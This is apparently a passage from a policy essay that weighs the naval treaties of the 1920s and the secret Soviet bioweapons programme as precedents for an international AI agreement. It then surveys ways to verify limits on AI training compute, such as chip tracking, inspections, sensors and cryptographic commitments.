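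The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, told colleagues that Japan's national strength was far below that of Britain and the United States, so it was to Japan's advantage to keep them "tied down" to a 10:10:6 naval ratio. Navy officials in Tokyo agreed that Japan could not match American numbers if the conference failed, and they saw the ratio as a limit on the United States more than on Japan.

Hoffman estimates that Japan would have had 55 per cent of American strength without a treaty, compared with the 60 per cent the treaty allowed. On an American fleet of 525,000 tons, the difference is about 26,000 tons, less than one new battleship. The United States therefore conceded little, even though it gave up 771,000 tons of ships built or planned and Japan gave up only 415,000. The estimate presumably assumes that Congress would have paid to finish the American ships, which was far from certain.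 If Congress hadn't, Japan might have done better in an open race, and the treaty would have restrained Japan more than the United States.

The threat of an open race seems to have persuaded Japan to sign. Harding said privately that he would first talk sweetly to the other naval powers, and that if they refused and it came to a race, "the United States is going to go to it". British ministers also expected the United States to outbuild them. This supports Bessent's view that American strength gets rivals to negotiate. It is better evidence than the Geneva talks of 2024, because the rivals accepted real limits. But Harding was also willing to trade away some of that strength, and offered to give up more ships than anyone else.

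### The islands nobody fortified

The ban on new Pacific bases is the best evidence that the treaty favoured Japan. It applied to both countries but limited the United States more, because American ships fighting in East Asia would be thousands of miles from home and need somewhere to refuel and repair. The diplomatic historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted by Krepon, concluded that the smaller Japanese fleet could hardly invade the eastern Pacific, but that the lack of American bases gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

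In 1919 American planners recommended a first-class naval base on Guam, but the treaty prevented it. When the ban expired, the United States still didn't build one. In 1938 a board of naval officers advised that a strong base there would make the Philippines practically immune to a major attack. The navy's chief, Admiral William Leahy, estimated that making Guam hard to capture would cost about $80 million. The navy asked for only $5 million to improve the harbour, and in February 1939 the House of Representatives voted 205 to 168 to strike that out, partly because opponents suspected that fortification would follow.

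The vote makes it hard to blame the treaty for Guam's lack of a base over the whole period up to 1941, though it doesn't prove that Congress would have refused one in 1922, when defending Guam was less likely to provoke a war. Congress had also spent almost nothing on fortifying Hawaii, even though the treaty allowed it throughout.

### A failure, or a decade of savings?

Costlow treats the treaties mainly as a warning, because competition moved to whatever they left out. Japan took the lead in heavy cruisers, which its navy intended as substitutes for battleships. Krepon, who is generally friendlier to arms control, calls the ten-year naval holiday a "fiction" for the same reason. Relations between Japan and the United States did not improve either. Japan's defence policy began to treat war between them as inevitable at about the time that, according to the historian Sadao Asada, neither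 navy could "conduct offensive operations".

Others credit the treaties with saving money, which was their purpose. The study for the disarmament agency finds that economic self-interest counted at least as much as the desire for peace. Japan completed no new battleships for about fifteen years, and its prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told parliament that the conference would leave a little surplus for the future. Hoffman says that American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level and stayed near that lower level until 1934. That figure exaggerates the treaty's effect, since 1918 was a war year and Congress was cutting spending anyway. Even so, three governments avoided paying for a generation of battleships that aircraft would soon make vulnerable.

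This was partly luck, because the admirals would have preferred more battleships. With battleships restricted, the navies converted unfinished hulls into carriers, including *Lexington*, *Saratoga* and Japan's *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

The treaties did not prevent war in 1941, but they had expired by then. A fairer comparison is with an unrestricted race through the 1920s, which they seem to have delayed by more than a decade with only a modest disadvantage to the United States. They did not clearly favour defectors in general, but they left Japan a real advantage in East Asian waters, which American politicians then increased by not building up to the treaty limits.

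### From battleships to AI

The naval treaties worked as well as they did because battleships are easy to count and slow to build. The drafters could list every ship by name, and *Yamato* took nearly four years from keel-laying to trials, so even a government that wasted three years had time to recover. A developer can finish a large training run in months, so a similar delay in responding to a broken AI agreement could do far more harm. Cheating by 20 or 30 per cent was also tolerable because a somewhat heavier cruiser is only somewhat better, whereas cheating by the same margin might bring a much larger advantage with AI that improves itself.

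R Street says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, since a count of a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) does not track its capability. But tonnage didn't track fighting power well either. A ton of aircraft carrier turned out to add much more fighting power than a ton of battleship, and the Mogami cruisers became far more dangerous when Japan replaced their guns. Negotiators needed to limit something that they could count and that navies could not easily do without. Whether computing power could serve the same purpose is a question about verification that we can't settle from the naval record.

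The naval record is more useful on withdrawal than on cheating. Drafters of an AI agreement could copy the escalator clauses and the two-year notice, though probably with a shorter notice period. They would also need to look for the AI equivalent of the Mogami turrets, such as a stock of chips that is legal to own and quick to put to forbidden use. The United States would have to keep its chip factories, power supply and research teams ready for a race while the limits held, which Congress failed to do with shipyards under the naval treaties.

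## What does the secret Soviet bioweapons programme show?

Japan left the naval treaties openly, but the Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it until at least 1992. Critics of an AI deal find this precedent more frightening because the countries that kept the treaty did not know what they were facing.

### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile but continued defensive research. Critics of an AI pause warn against this kind of unilateral halt, though in this case American officials thought the weapons had little military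 use.

Britain, which had also abandoned its programme, proposed a treaty. Moscow opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with Washington. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two governments dropped the British draft's provisions for on-site verification and its ban on research. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

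### A weapons programme inside a drug industry

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet bioweapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret edict that year that also ordered the creation of Biopreparat. Biopreparat was supposedly a civilian organisation but reported to a directorate of the General Staff. The Soviet Union's large industry for growing microbes to make medicines and food supplements gave it a believable cover.

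Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published an 890-page history of the programme in 2012, based partly on interviews with scientists who had worked in it. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight standby plants could together have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if Soviet leaders had expected a major war with the United States.

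The number of staff is less certain. A review of the 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for the book, gives a figure of up to 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, but doesn't make clear how many worked in the programme at once. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that only 1,000 to 2,000 of the scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

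The Soviet Union expanded the programme partly because its biologists needed money. In the late 1960s, by one insider's account, Soviet commanders had considered ending the old programme because it achieved so little. But the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West after Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, had suppressed genetics for a generation. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would refuse to pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas isn't sure that the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential advocate.

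The KGB also told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were cheating by still developing biological weapons, and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

Washington had encouraged this suspicion. Until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the American programme was continuing in secret. The Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought such stories may have led the Soviets to expand their work on anthrax. But in 2014 Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the broader decision to violate the treaty.

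### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. They found 77 cases, 66 of them fatal. They could establish where 66 of the patients lived and worked, and placed 60 of them in a strip about 4 kilometres long that began at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

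The date came from five army reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes near the facility from Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday between their arrival and the first illnesses. Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 that day, and estimated the amount at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the release to workers removing a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replacing it.

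The accident did not end the programme. Soviet officials closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

### Two defectors and a confession

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's main laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

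In March 1990 the two governments formally asked Moscow to shut the programme down. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen more times by July 1991 that their leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister, without success. Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Internal documents published by the journalist David Hoffman (2010) show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up as these protests arrived.

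Ken Alibek, another Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1992 and supplied more details. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had run an offensive programme. He promised to abolish the programme and dismiss the officers who ran it, but left them in their posts. That September, Russia agreed to give the United States and Britain access to its military biological facilities. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

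Under Vladimir Putin, Russia took back Yeltsin's admission and said the Soviet work had been purely defensive. In April 2024 the US State Department concluded that Russia has an offensive programme, as Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say* reports. Russia says it is modernising its laboratories for defence.

A hawk can fairly infer that a rival may sign a treaty, hide an enormous violation inside an ordinary industry and go unpunished. The West even helped pay to convert the Biopreparat plants to civilian work. But whether China could do the same with AI depends on why the Soviet Union got away with it.

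### Would inspections have caught it?

The negotiators had removed inspections from the treaty before anyone signed it, so the case is good evidence of what can happen without verification, but much weaker evidence about whether verification works.

Inspectors would have had a hard job. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that a laboratory can use the same equipment and processes to make a medicine or a weapon, and that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible. James Lewis recalls in a CEPA article that early proposals even considered restricting breweries. False alarms are also dangerous. Lewis cites a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the United States bombed after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons.

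But inspectors can be useful without catching everything. Christopher Park, a former State Department arms control expert, says in the Portside article that they only have to "raise the cost of cheating". A visit that forces a violator to move or destroy its material can delay a programme even if the inspectors find nothing. To hide its programme from inspectors, the Soviet Union would have had to do this repeatedly at dozens of sites without a mistake.

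Hawks might reply that Moscow would never have signed a treaty with real inspections, and they are probably right. Russia kept its military laboratories closed in the 1990s even when it was weak and needed Western help. But a Soviet refusal would have warned Washington before it signed anything. The United States was reluctant too, and in 2001 it refused to support a verification proposal after years of negotiation. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but by December Fluegel had seen no further action.

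The 1990s also provide a limited test of what access can achieve. Western aid programmes brought outsiders into the Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry facilities, and Leitenberg writes that this gave assurance that the facilities were doing legitimate civilian work. Serious doubts remain about the three military laboratories that outsiders could not enter. This is some evidence for inspections, though Russia may have opened the sites where it had least to hide.

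Inspections would also have helped the United States, which had closed its programme but had no agreed way to prove this to Moscow apart from the occasional tour. A right to visit American laboratories regularly might have made the KGB's story harder to believe. But it might have changed nothing, because Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats to win money for weapons. Under an AI agreement, Chinese officials would likewise want proof that American companies had stopped.

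### Why did suspicion lead to so little?

The R Street Institute overstates the case when it says that the countries that kept the convention "never saw the defection coming". Reports of the Sverdlovsk outbreak reached the Western press early in 1980, and American analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring, according to the National Security Archive. That March, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's secret *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* described the site as a military facility that had "long been suspected" of research on biological weapons. The committee considered other explanations, including a badly run vaccine programme, but found a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active weapons programme there.

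But the State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but thought the evidence did not show that the facility was currently making weapons. Both views were reasonable without access to the site. An outbreak could show that anthrax had escaped, but not how many other places were producing it.

The Soviet cover story was also convincing enough to divide Western experts. In 1988 two Soviet doctors visited the United States and described 96 cases, which they blamed on infected animals and meat. Four scientists who later worked on the 1994 study attended the meetings and found the doctors' account plausible, though they wanted more evidence. The publication that carried Matthew Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that year also called on both countries to open their declared biodefence facilities to each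 other's scientists. Meselson had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk for years, but his team could not begin its study there until June 1992. Relatives of the dead could have told investigators much of what they needed to know in 1979.

After Pasechnik defected, Washington and London had the evidence they had lacked. But they were dealing with Gorbachev over German reunification and the end of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and presumably did not want a public break with him over laboratories. Gorbachev's own position was weak, and Leitenberg writes that Soviet military officials habitually lied to him. So the proof came late and then achieved little, and inspectors alone would not have solved that second problem.

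### What did the United States lose by complying?

The United States gave up very little by signing the treaty, because Nixon had renounced biological weapons more than two years earlier. The Central Committee had approved the expansion of the Soviet programme before the Soviet Union signed. Even without a treaty, the United States would probably have had no biological weapons and the Soviet Union a great many.

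The Soviet arsenal was also less useful than its size suggests. The military developed sprays and small bombs for aircraft that could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that it had put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles. Western Europe and China were the likely targets. According to Zilinskas, Soviet planners might have wanted to use smallpox or plague against Americans who had survived a nuclear war, but that would have added little to the deterrence the Soviet Union already had. Moscow also couldn't use the weapons to deter anyone, because it had to keep them secret.

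Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. This supports the American judgement of 1969, but it is less comforting for Europeans, because the Soviet programme also developed diseases of livestock and crops. Zilinskas thinks all the NATO countries were poorly prepared for an attack with these diseases, even one that didn't involve nuclear weapons. If the treaty made them complacent about protecting their farms, complying with it did make them less safe.

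The Portside article credits the convention with closing more than 20 offensive programmes around the world. It doesn't explain how many would have closed anyway, but a full account of what the convention achieved would have to include these closures. The Soviet violation was the convention's worst failure, but it didn't make the convention worthless to other countries.

### One defector in seventeen years

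The case is most discouraging for anyone who expects leaks to expose a violation. MIRI's draft AI treaty relies partly on whistleblowers to monitor research. Pasechnik did not defect until about seventeen years after the expanded Soviet programme began, though thousands of people must have known they were working on something forbidden.

The Soviet state made leaks unlikely. It created a special clearance for the programme, and even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how senior leaders made their decisions. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners and analysts about Soviet strategy, and Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" never appear in the two volumes of results. Scientists who believed the KGB's briefings also thought they were matching an American programme, so they had less reason to feel guilty.

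Suppose that 10,000 people at any one time knew enough to expose the programme. Over seventeen years, that is 170,000 person-years, with one defection. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 knowledgeable staff would go an average of 170 years between defections. Chinese AI researchers may be much more likely to talk, because many of them publish, travel abroad and change employers. If they were a hundred times as likely, the average wait would be under two years, though a government could bring the rate back towards the Soviet one by moving its researchers to a closed site. The staff numbers and the hundredfold increase are invented.

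Pasechnik's defection still mattered a great deal, because he corrected a tenfold error that satellites and intercepted signals had not revealed. Governments therefore have good reason to protect whistleblowers, but they would be unwise to sign a treaty that depended on one appearing in time.

### Are data centres harder to hide than germ factories?

AI is dual use in much the same way as biotechnology, and a few people in an ordinary office can do the research. R Street argues that a compliant AI research programme looks the same as one that breaks a treaty. This is about right for research but less convincing for the largest training runs. A biologist can grow anthrax in equipment made for brewing beer, but these runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

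However, the size of data centres is less reassuring than it seems. The Soviet programme also had dozens of sites, some very large. The Americans knew where the Sverdlovsk facility was and had suspected it for years, but they couldn't see what people were doing inside. Satellites can likewise show that a data centre exists, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

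AI has one important advantage for treaty drafters, because they can limit the amount of computing used in training. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work with dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, so an inspector has to judge why a laboratory is doing it. American analysts faced this difficulty in 1980, when they argued that Sverdlovsk must have held more anthrax than any peaceful purpose required. A limit on training would avoid this problem if inspectors could reliably measure computing.

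The Soviet case is more worrying for AI because AI has more military value than biological weapons. Moscow could have used its biological weapons only by starting or escalating a terrible war. A government with a secret AI lead could use it every day for hacking, weapons design and further AI research without revealing it. It would therefore have more reason to cheat than the Soviet Union did, and the country that complied would have more to lose.

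The earlier formula, (M − R) / (M − U), gives the highest risk of undetected cheating at which a deal is still worth signing. With biological weapons, U (complying while the other side cheats) was only slightly worse for the United States than R (no limit), because Moscow would have had the weapons with or without a treaty. The formula gives 100 per cent when U equals R, so with the two this close, the treaty was worth signing even with a partner who would very probably cheat. For AI, the earlier example of a catastrophic secret breakthrough gave a limit of only 10 per cent. On those numbers, it would be reckless to sign an AI agreement with as little verification as the Biological Weapons Convention.

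The higher stakes should also make governments more careful. American officials thought biological weapons were nearly useless, which presumably made it easier to accept a ban without inspectors. They are unlikely to be as relaxed about AI. They would also have much less time to interpret a warning. The United States could survive a twelve-year argument about what had happened at Sverdlovsk, but even a year might be too long if a rival's AI had begun to improve itself.

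## Can limits on AI development be verified?

An AI agreement would need much better verification than the Biological Weapons Convention had. McGuire calls any such agreement "impossible to verify", and the R Street Institute thinks nobody could tell whether a research programme was complying.

Neither explains this at length, but a strong case can be made for it. A trained model is a computer file, which is much easier to hide than a battleship, and an outsider can't easily tell what a data centre's chips are doing. The government under suspicion controls the building, the staff and the electricity. Inspectors would want to see a company's most valuable secrets, which gives the company a good reason to keep them out. An honest government would therefore obey limits without knowing whether its rival did too.

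People who design verification systems accept part of this objection. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that governments could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. So the two sides disagree mostly about whether engineers can build the missing tools and whether governments would allow their use.

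### Seeing enough without seeing too much

According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020), rivals who arm against each other could often get the same result by negotiating, without paying for the weapons, but they very seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state. A rival could use the same information to learn about other capabilities or to choose targets, according to the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

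Suppose inspectors need to see 60 per cent of a site's activity to be confident that nothing forbidden is happening, but the owner thinks it dangerous to show more than 40 per cent. The two sides may then be unable to reach an agreement even if both want one. Better technology could make a deal possible if it gave inspectors the same confidence from seeing, say, 35 per cent.

Inspections carry a greater risk of theft with AI than with most weapons. An inspector can't steal a missile by looking at it, but a spy who copied a model's weights would have the model.

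Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and are mixed together throughout the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to find a violation. When they are also mixed together, a close inspection exposes a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty.

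AI is close to this worst case. A battleship is easy to recognize and belongs to the navy, but a bank and an intelligence agency can use the same AI chip on the same day. Even to check a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use, perhaps in buildings that hold military secrets. Harack and colleagues advise governments to start keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections would expose less.

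### Four things an inspector has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the job into four parts. Inspectors need to know that:

1. the country has truthfully reported its large-scale computing;
2. the computing it reported follows the rules;
3. its known data centres aren't doing anything large that it left out;
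4. it has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, big enough to break the rules.

A cheater has to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false reports but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres, a cheater would do better to hide a data centre, and the inspectors would have only a 40 per cent chance of catching it. Even a very good device for monitoring declared chips therefore does little to prevent cheating if nobody can find the undeclared ones.

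In the RAND paper, Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. If each chip again does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, two thousand chips would do about 4 × 10²⁴ in two months. A developer could therefore exceed the treaty's ceiling with a run too small for the RAND paper's methods to catch reliably. A higher ceiling would be easier to verify but would allow more capable AI.

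*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts the methods by how much cooperation they need from the country being monitored. Satellites and spies need little or none, inspectors need permission to enter, and some technical methods need rules about the hardware.

### Finding the chips

Most proposals start with chips because chips are physical objects made in few factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how tracking could begin. Each country would declare its AI chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. Other inspectors would monitor the factories and add new chips to the same records. They could then follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

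*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would give governments 120 days to gather nearly all their AI chips into declared facilities. It would exempt clusters no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

Tracking should reveal the diversion of large numbers of new chips, but it would be much less effective for chips sold before tracking began. McGuire says Chinese buyers already evade export controls by smuggling American chips through third countries. But inspectors under a treaty would have China's formal cooperation, including access to its data centres, which American export officials generally lack.

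A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a signal and time the reply, since a distant chip can't reply as quickly as a near one. This would save governments some site visits, but it relies on a secret key inside the chip that proves its identity. If someone extracted the key, another device could reply in the chip's place.

Analysts can also look for data centres from space, without needing permission. A large data centre uses a great deal of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, so power lines, cooling equipment and infrared images can reveal it. But a data centre may look like an ordinary factory or be underground, and developers are learning to spread one training run across several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips than rely on detecting secret data centres.

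Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a useful supplement. To hide a data centre from satellites, a government would need unusual construction work, and the extra contractors might reveal it.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

At a declared site, inspectors can count chips, compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and check that nobody has tampered with the cameras. These checks would show that the chips are where they should be, but not whether they are training a forbidden model.

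Inspectors could check a company's account of a training run by repeating some of the work. The company would hand over a record of the run, including the code, the data and snapshots of the model along the way. Inspectors would rerun random segments on computers they trust and see whether they got roughly the same results. This should expose a made-up record, but researchers have found that a developer might be able to fake results it never computed. Inspectors would need further tests to catch this, and nobody has a complete set.

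Even an accurate record could be incomplete. Inspectors could therefore attach power meters and other sensors to the chips, estimate how much computing the chips had done, and compare that with the total the company reported. Any computing beyond the reported total might be a secret training run.

The sensors' imprecision would make them nearly useless for enforcing a strict limit on computation, but they would still be very good for enforcing a loose one. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 5 per cent leaves the work of 5,000 chips unaccounted for. On the same assumptions about speed, those chips could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about six days, but they would need 16 years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷.

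Sensitive equipment also produces false alarms. If inspectors checked 200 data centres every month and 1 per cent of the checks raised a false alarm, there would be 24 false alarms a year. Officials might start to ignore them, or quarrel over each one as US and Soviet officials did over Sverdlovsk.

Another approach is to install network monitors that would record random samples of the data that chips send each other. Inspectors would check whether the samples matched the reported work. To watch all the traffic, engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced equipment next to the chips. Monitors further away would be easier to install but would miss more of the traffic.

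Governments could restrict the traffic between chips instead of monitoring it. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions in text send out much less. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could serve customers, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the company's code, which makes this one of the more attractive ideas for rivals. The restriction would become less effective if developers found ways to train models with much less communication.

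The most detailed information would come from the AI chips, which could sign a record of everything they ran. But chip companies have a poor history of keeping such features secure. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke one of Intel's security chips in 2020, despite its high security rating. If engineers found a similar flaw in chips already in use, governments might have to replace them. Replacing about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023 would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 per chip. Chinese officials would also have to trust American chips, or American officials Chinese ones, because nobody can examine every part of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

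### Checking a secret without reading it

Inspectors may be able to test a company's code or weights without seeing them. Harack and colleagues explain how this could work in four steps.

1. As the chips work, approved hardware turns the data into short codes called cryptographic commitments. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but any change to the data would produce a different code.

2. The company gives the codes to the inspectors and keeps the data.

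3. Later, the company takes the data to a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and guard. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, so the company can't substitute something more innocent.

4. The computers run the inspectors' tests and release only the results, such as "pass" or "fail".

The tests can stay secret too, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass.

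Some verification methods already work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to the others. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely now for commercial models.

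However, the three participants wanted the demonstration to succeed, so we can learn little from it about a government that wanted to cheat. Harack himself warns against assuming that the current technology could withstand a serious attack by the United States or China. The neutral data centre would have to withstand such an attack, and it is still a proposal.

### People who might talk

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies can provide evidence about all four things inspectors need to establish. They may also reveal tampering with the equipment, since someone has to alter the chips or falsify the records.

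Frontier AI companies employ many people who could give inspectors information. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in companies' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who build data centres or supply parts. Inspectors could meet staff regularly and privately, show them some of what their employer had reported, and ask whether it was true. Rewards for informants might also help.

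But a cheating government could use a small, carefully chosen team and watch it closely. The Soviet bioweapons programme had one important defector in about seventeen years. As AI takes over more programming and research, a secret project may also need fewer people.

Combining several unreliable methods could produce a fairly reliable system. Suppose six methods each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation. If they work independently, the chance that all six miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. If there were a 50 per cent chance that China would try to cheat, the risk of undetected cheating would be about 6 per cent. That is below the 10 per cent limit in the earlier example of a catastrophic secret breakthrough.

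It is generous to assume that the six methods would fail independently. One government would control the site, its guards and its staff, so a single well-planned deception might defeat several methods at once. If it defeated all six, having six would be no better than having one. But if the cheater tampers with one method, another may detect it, which Baker and colleagues consider a major advantage of combining them.

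### How soon could it work?

The methods differ greatly in what they would expose and how ready they are.

| Method | What the rival would learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | How many chips a country has, and where | Counts and cameras could start now; remote tracking needs more secure chips |
| Satellite and infrared images | Little that it doesn't already collect | In use |
| Inspecting declared sites | The size, layout and equipment of data centres | Could start now |
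| Repeating training and measuring power | Code, data and weights, unless trusted computers protect them | Important technical problems unsolved |
| Network monitors | Traffic that could expose a model, without similar protection | Needs new devices and tests |
| Security features in AI chips | Only test results, if the security holds | On sale, but probably too weak against a major power |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff reveal beyond the agreed questions | Could start now, with uncertain results |
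| Intelligence agencies | Whatever they can obtain without permission | In use |

Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years to spread. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

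The shortest estimates look optimistic because so many devices might be needed. Precise measurements might require a sensor or monitor for every AI chip in a data centre, and Nvidia was on course to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. Using one sensor for each rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise.

There are other reasons for caution. The field is young. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* dates its beginning to 2020, a month before the release of GPT-3. The main reports also share contributors. Aaron Scher worked on three of them, including MIRI's draft treaty, and Miles Brundage on two, so the reports' agreement shouldn't count as several independent opinions. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts but describe their paper as an early draft without formal peer review. They expect a determined state could get around the technical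 methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Harack and colleagues concluded that a few years of intense effort could probably make rules about data centres verifiable, which supports the optimists. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work. Their conclusion is good evidence that there is no obvious technical barrier, but it can't replace a test in which skilled people try to cheat.

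### Research that needs little computing

A better algorithm can begin as a few lines of code, and chip inspectors would have no reason to notice it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. Their draft agreement does not restrict training runs below 10²² operations, so a developer could legally train such a model without telling anyone.

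Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of normal progress at once. Another discovery like this could make the thresholds obsolete before inspectors knew about it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, which would make the draft's ban on it easier to enforce. Inspectors would interview these people and check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

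This might catch a company that wanted to use its discovery openly, but it is much less likely to catch a small group that kept quiet. Researchers often need large experiments to find out which ideas work, so a limit might slow the research anyway, though nobody knows by how much. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back a given level of ability indefinitely. They see it as a way to watch the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences.

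### Chips already scattered, and chips made in China

Companies and universities in many countries already own AI chips, and sales records won't locate all of them. The draft treaty sensibly exempts small clusters, since inspectors can't visit everyone with a few chips. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, but it could pass 10²², the level at which developers must report a run, in less than three weeks. The exemption therefore makes the reporting rule much harder to enforce than the ceiling. The draft also forbids owners to link exempt clusters, so inspectors would have to check for that too. Harack and colleagues add that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so governments would have to restrict those cards too or leave another gap.

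Chips that China makes for itself are a separate problem, because American companies have no sales records for them. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and Washington couldn't rely on security features that Chinese engineers had designed. External sensors and monitors would help because they could work with chips from either country.

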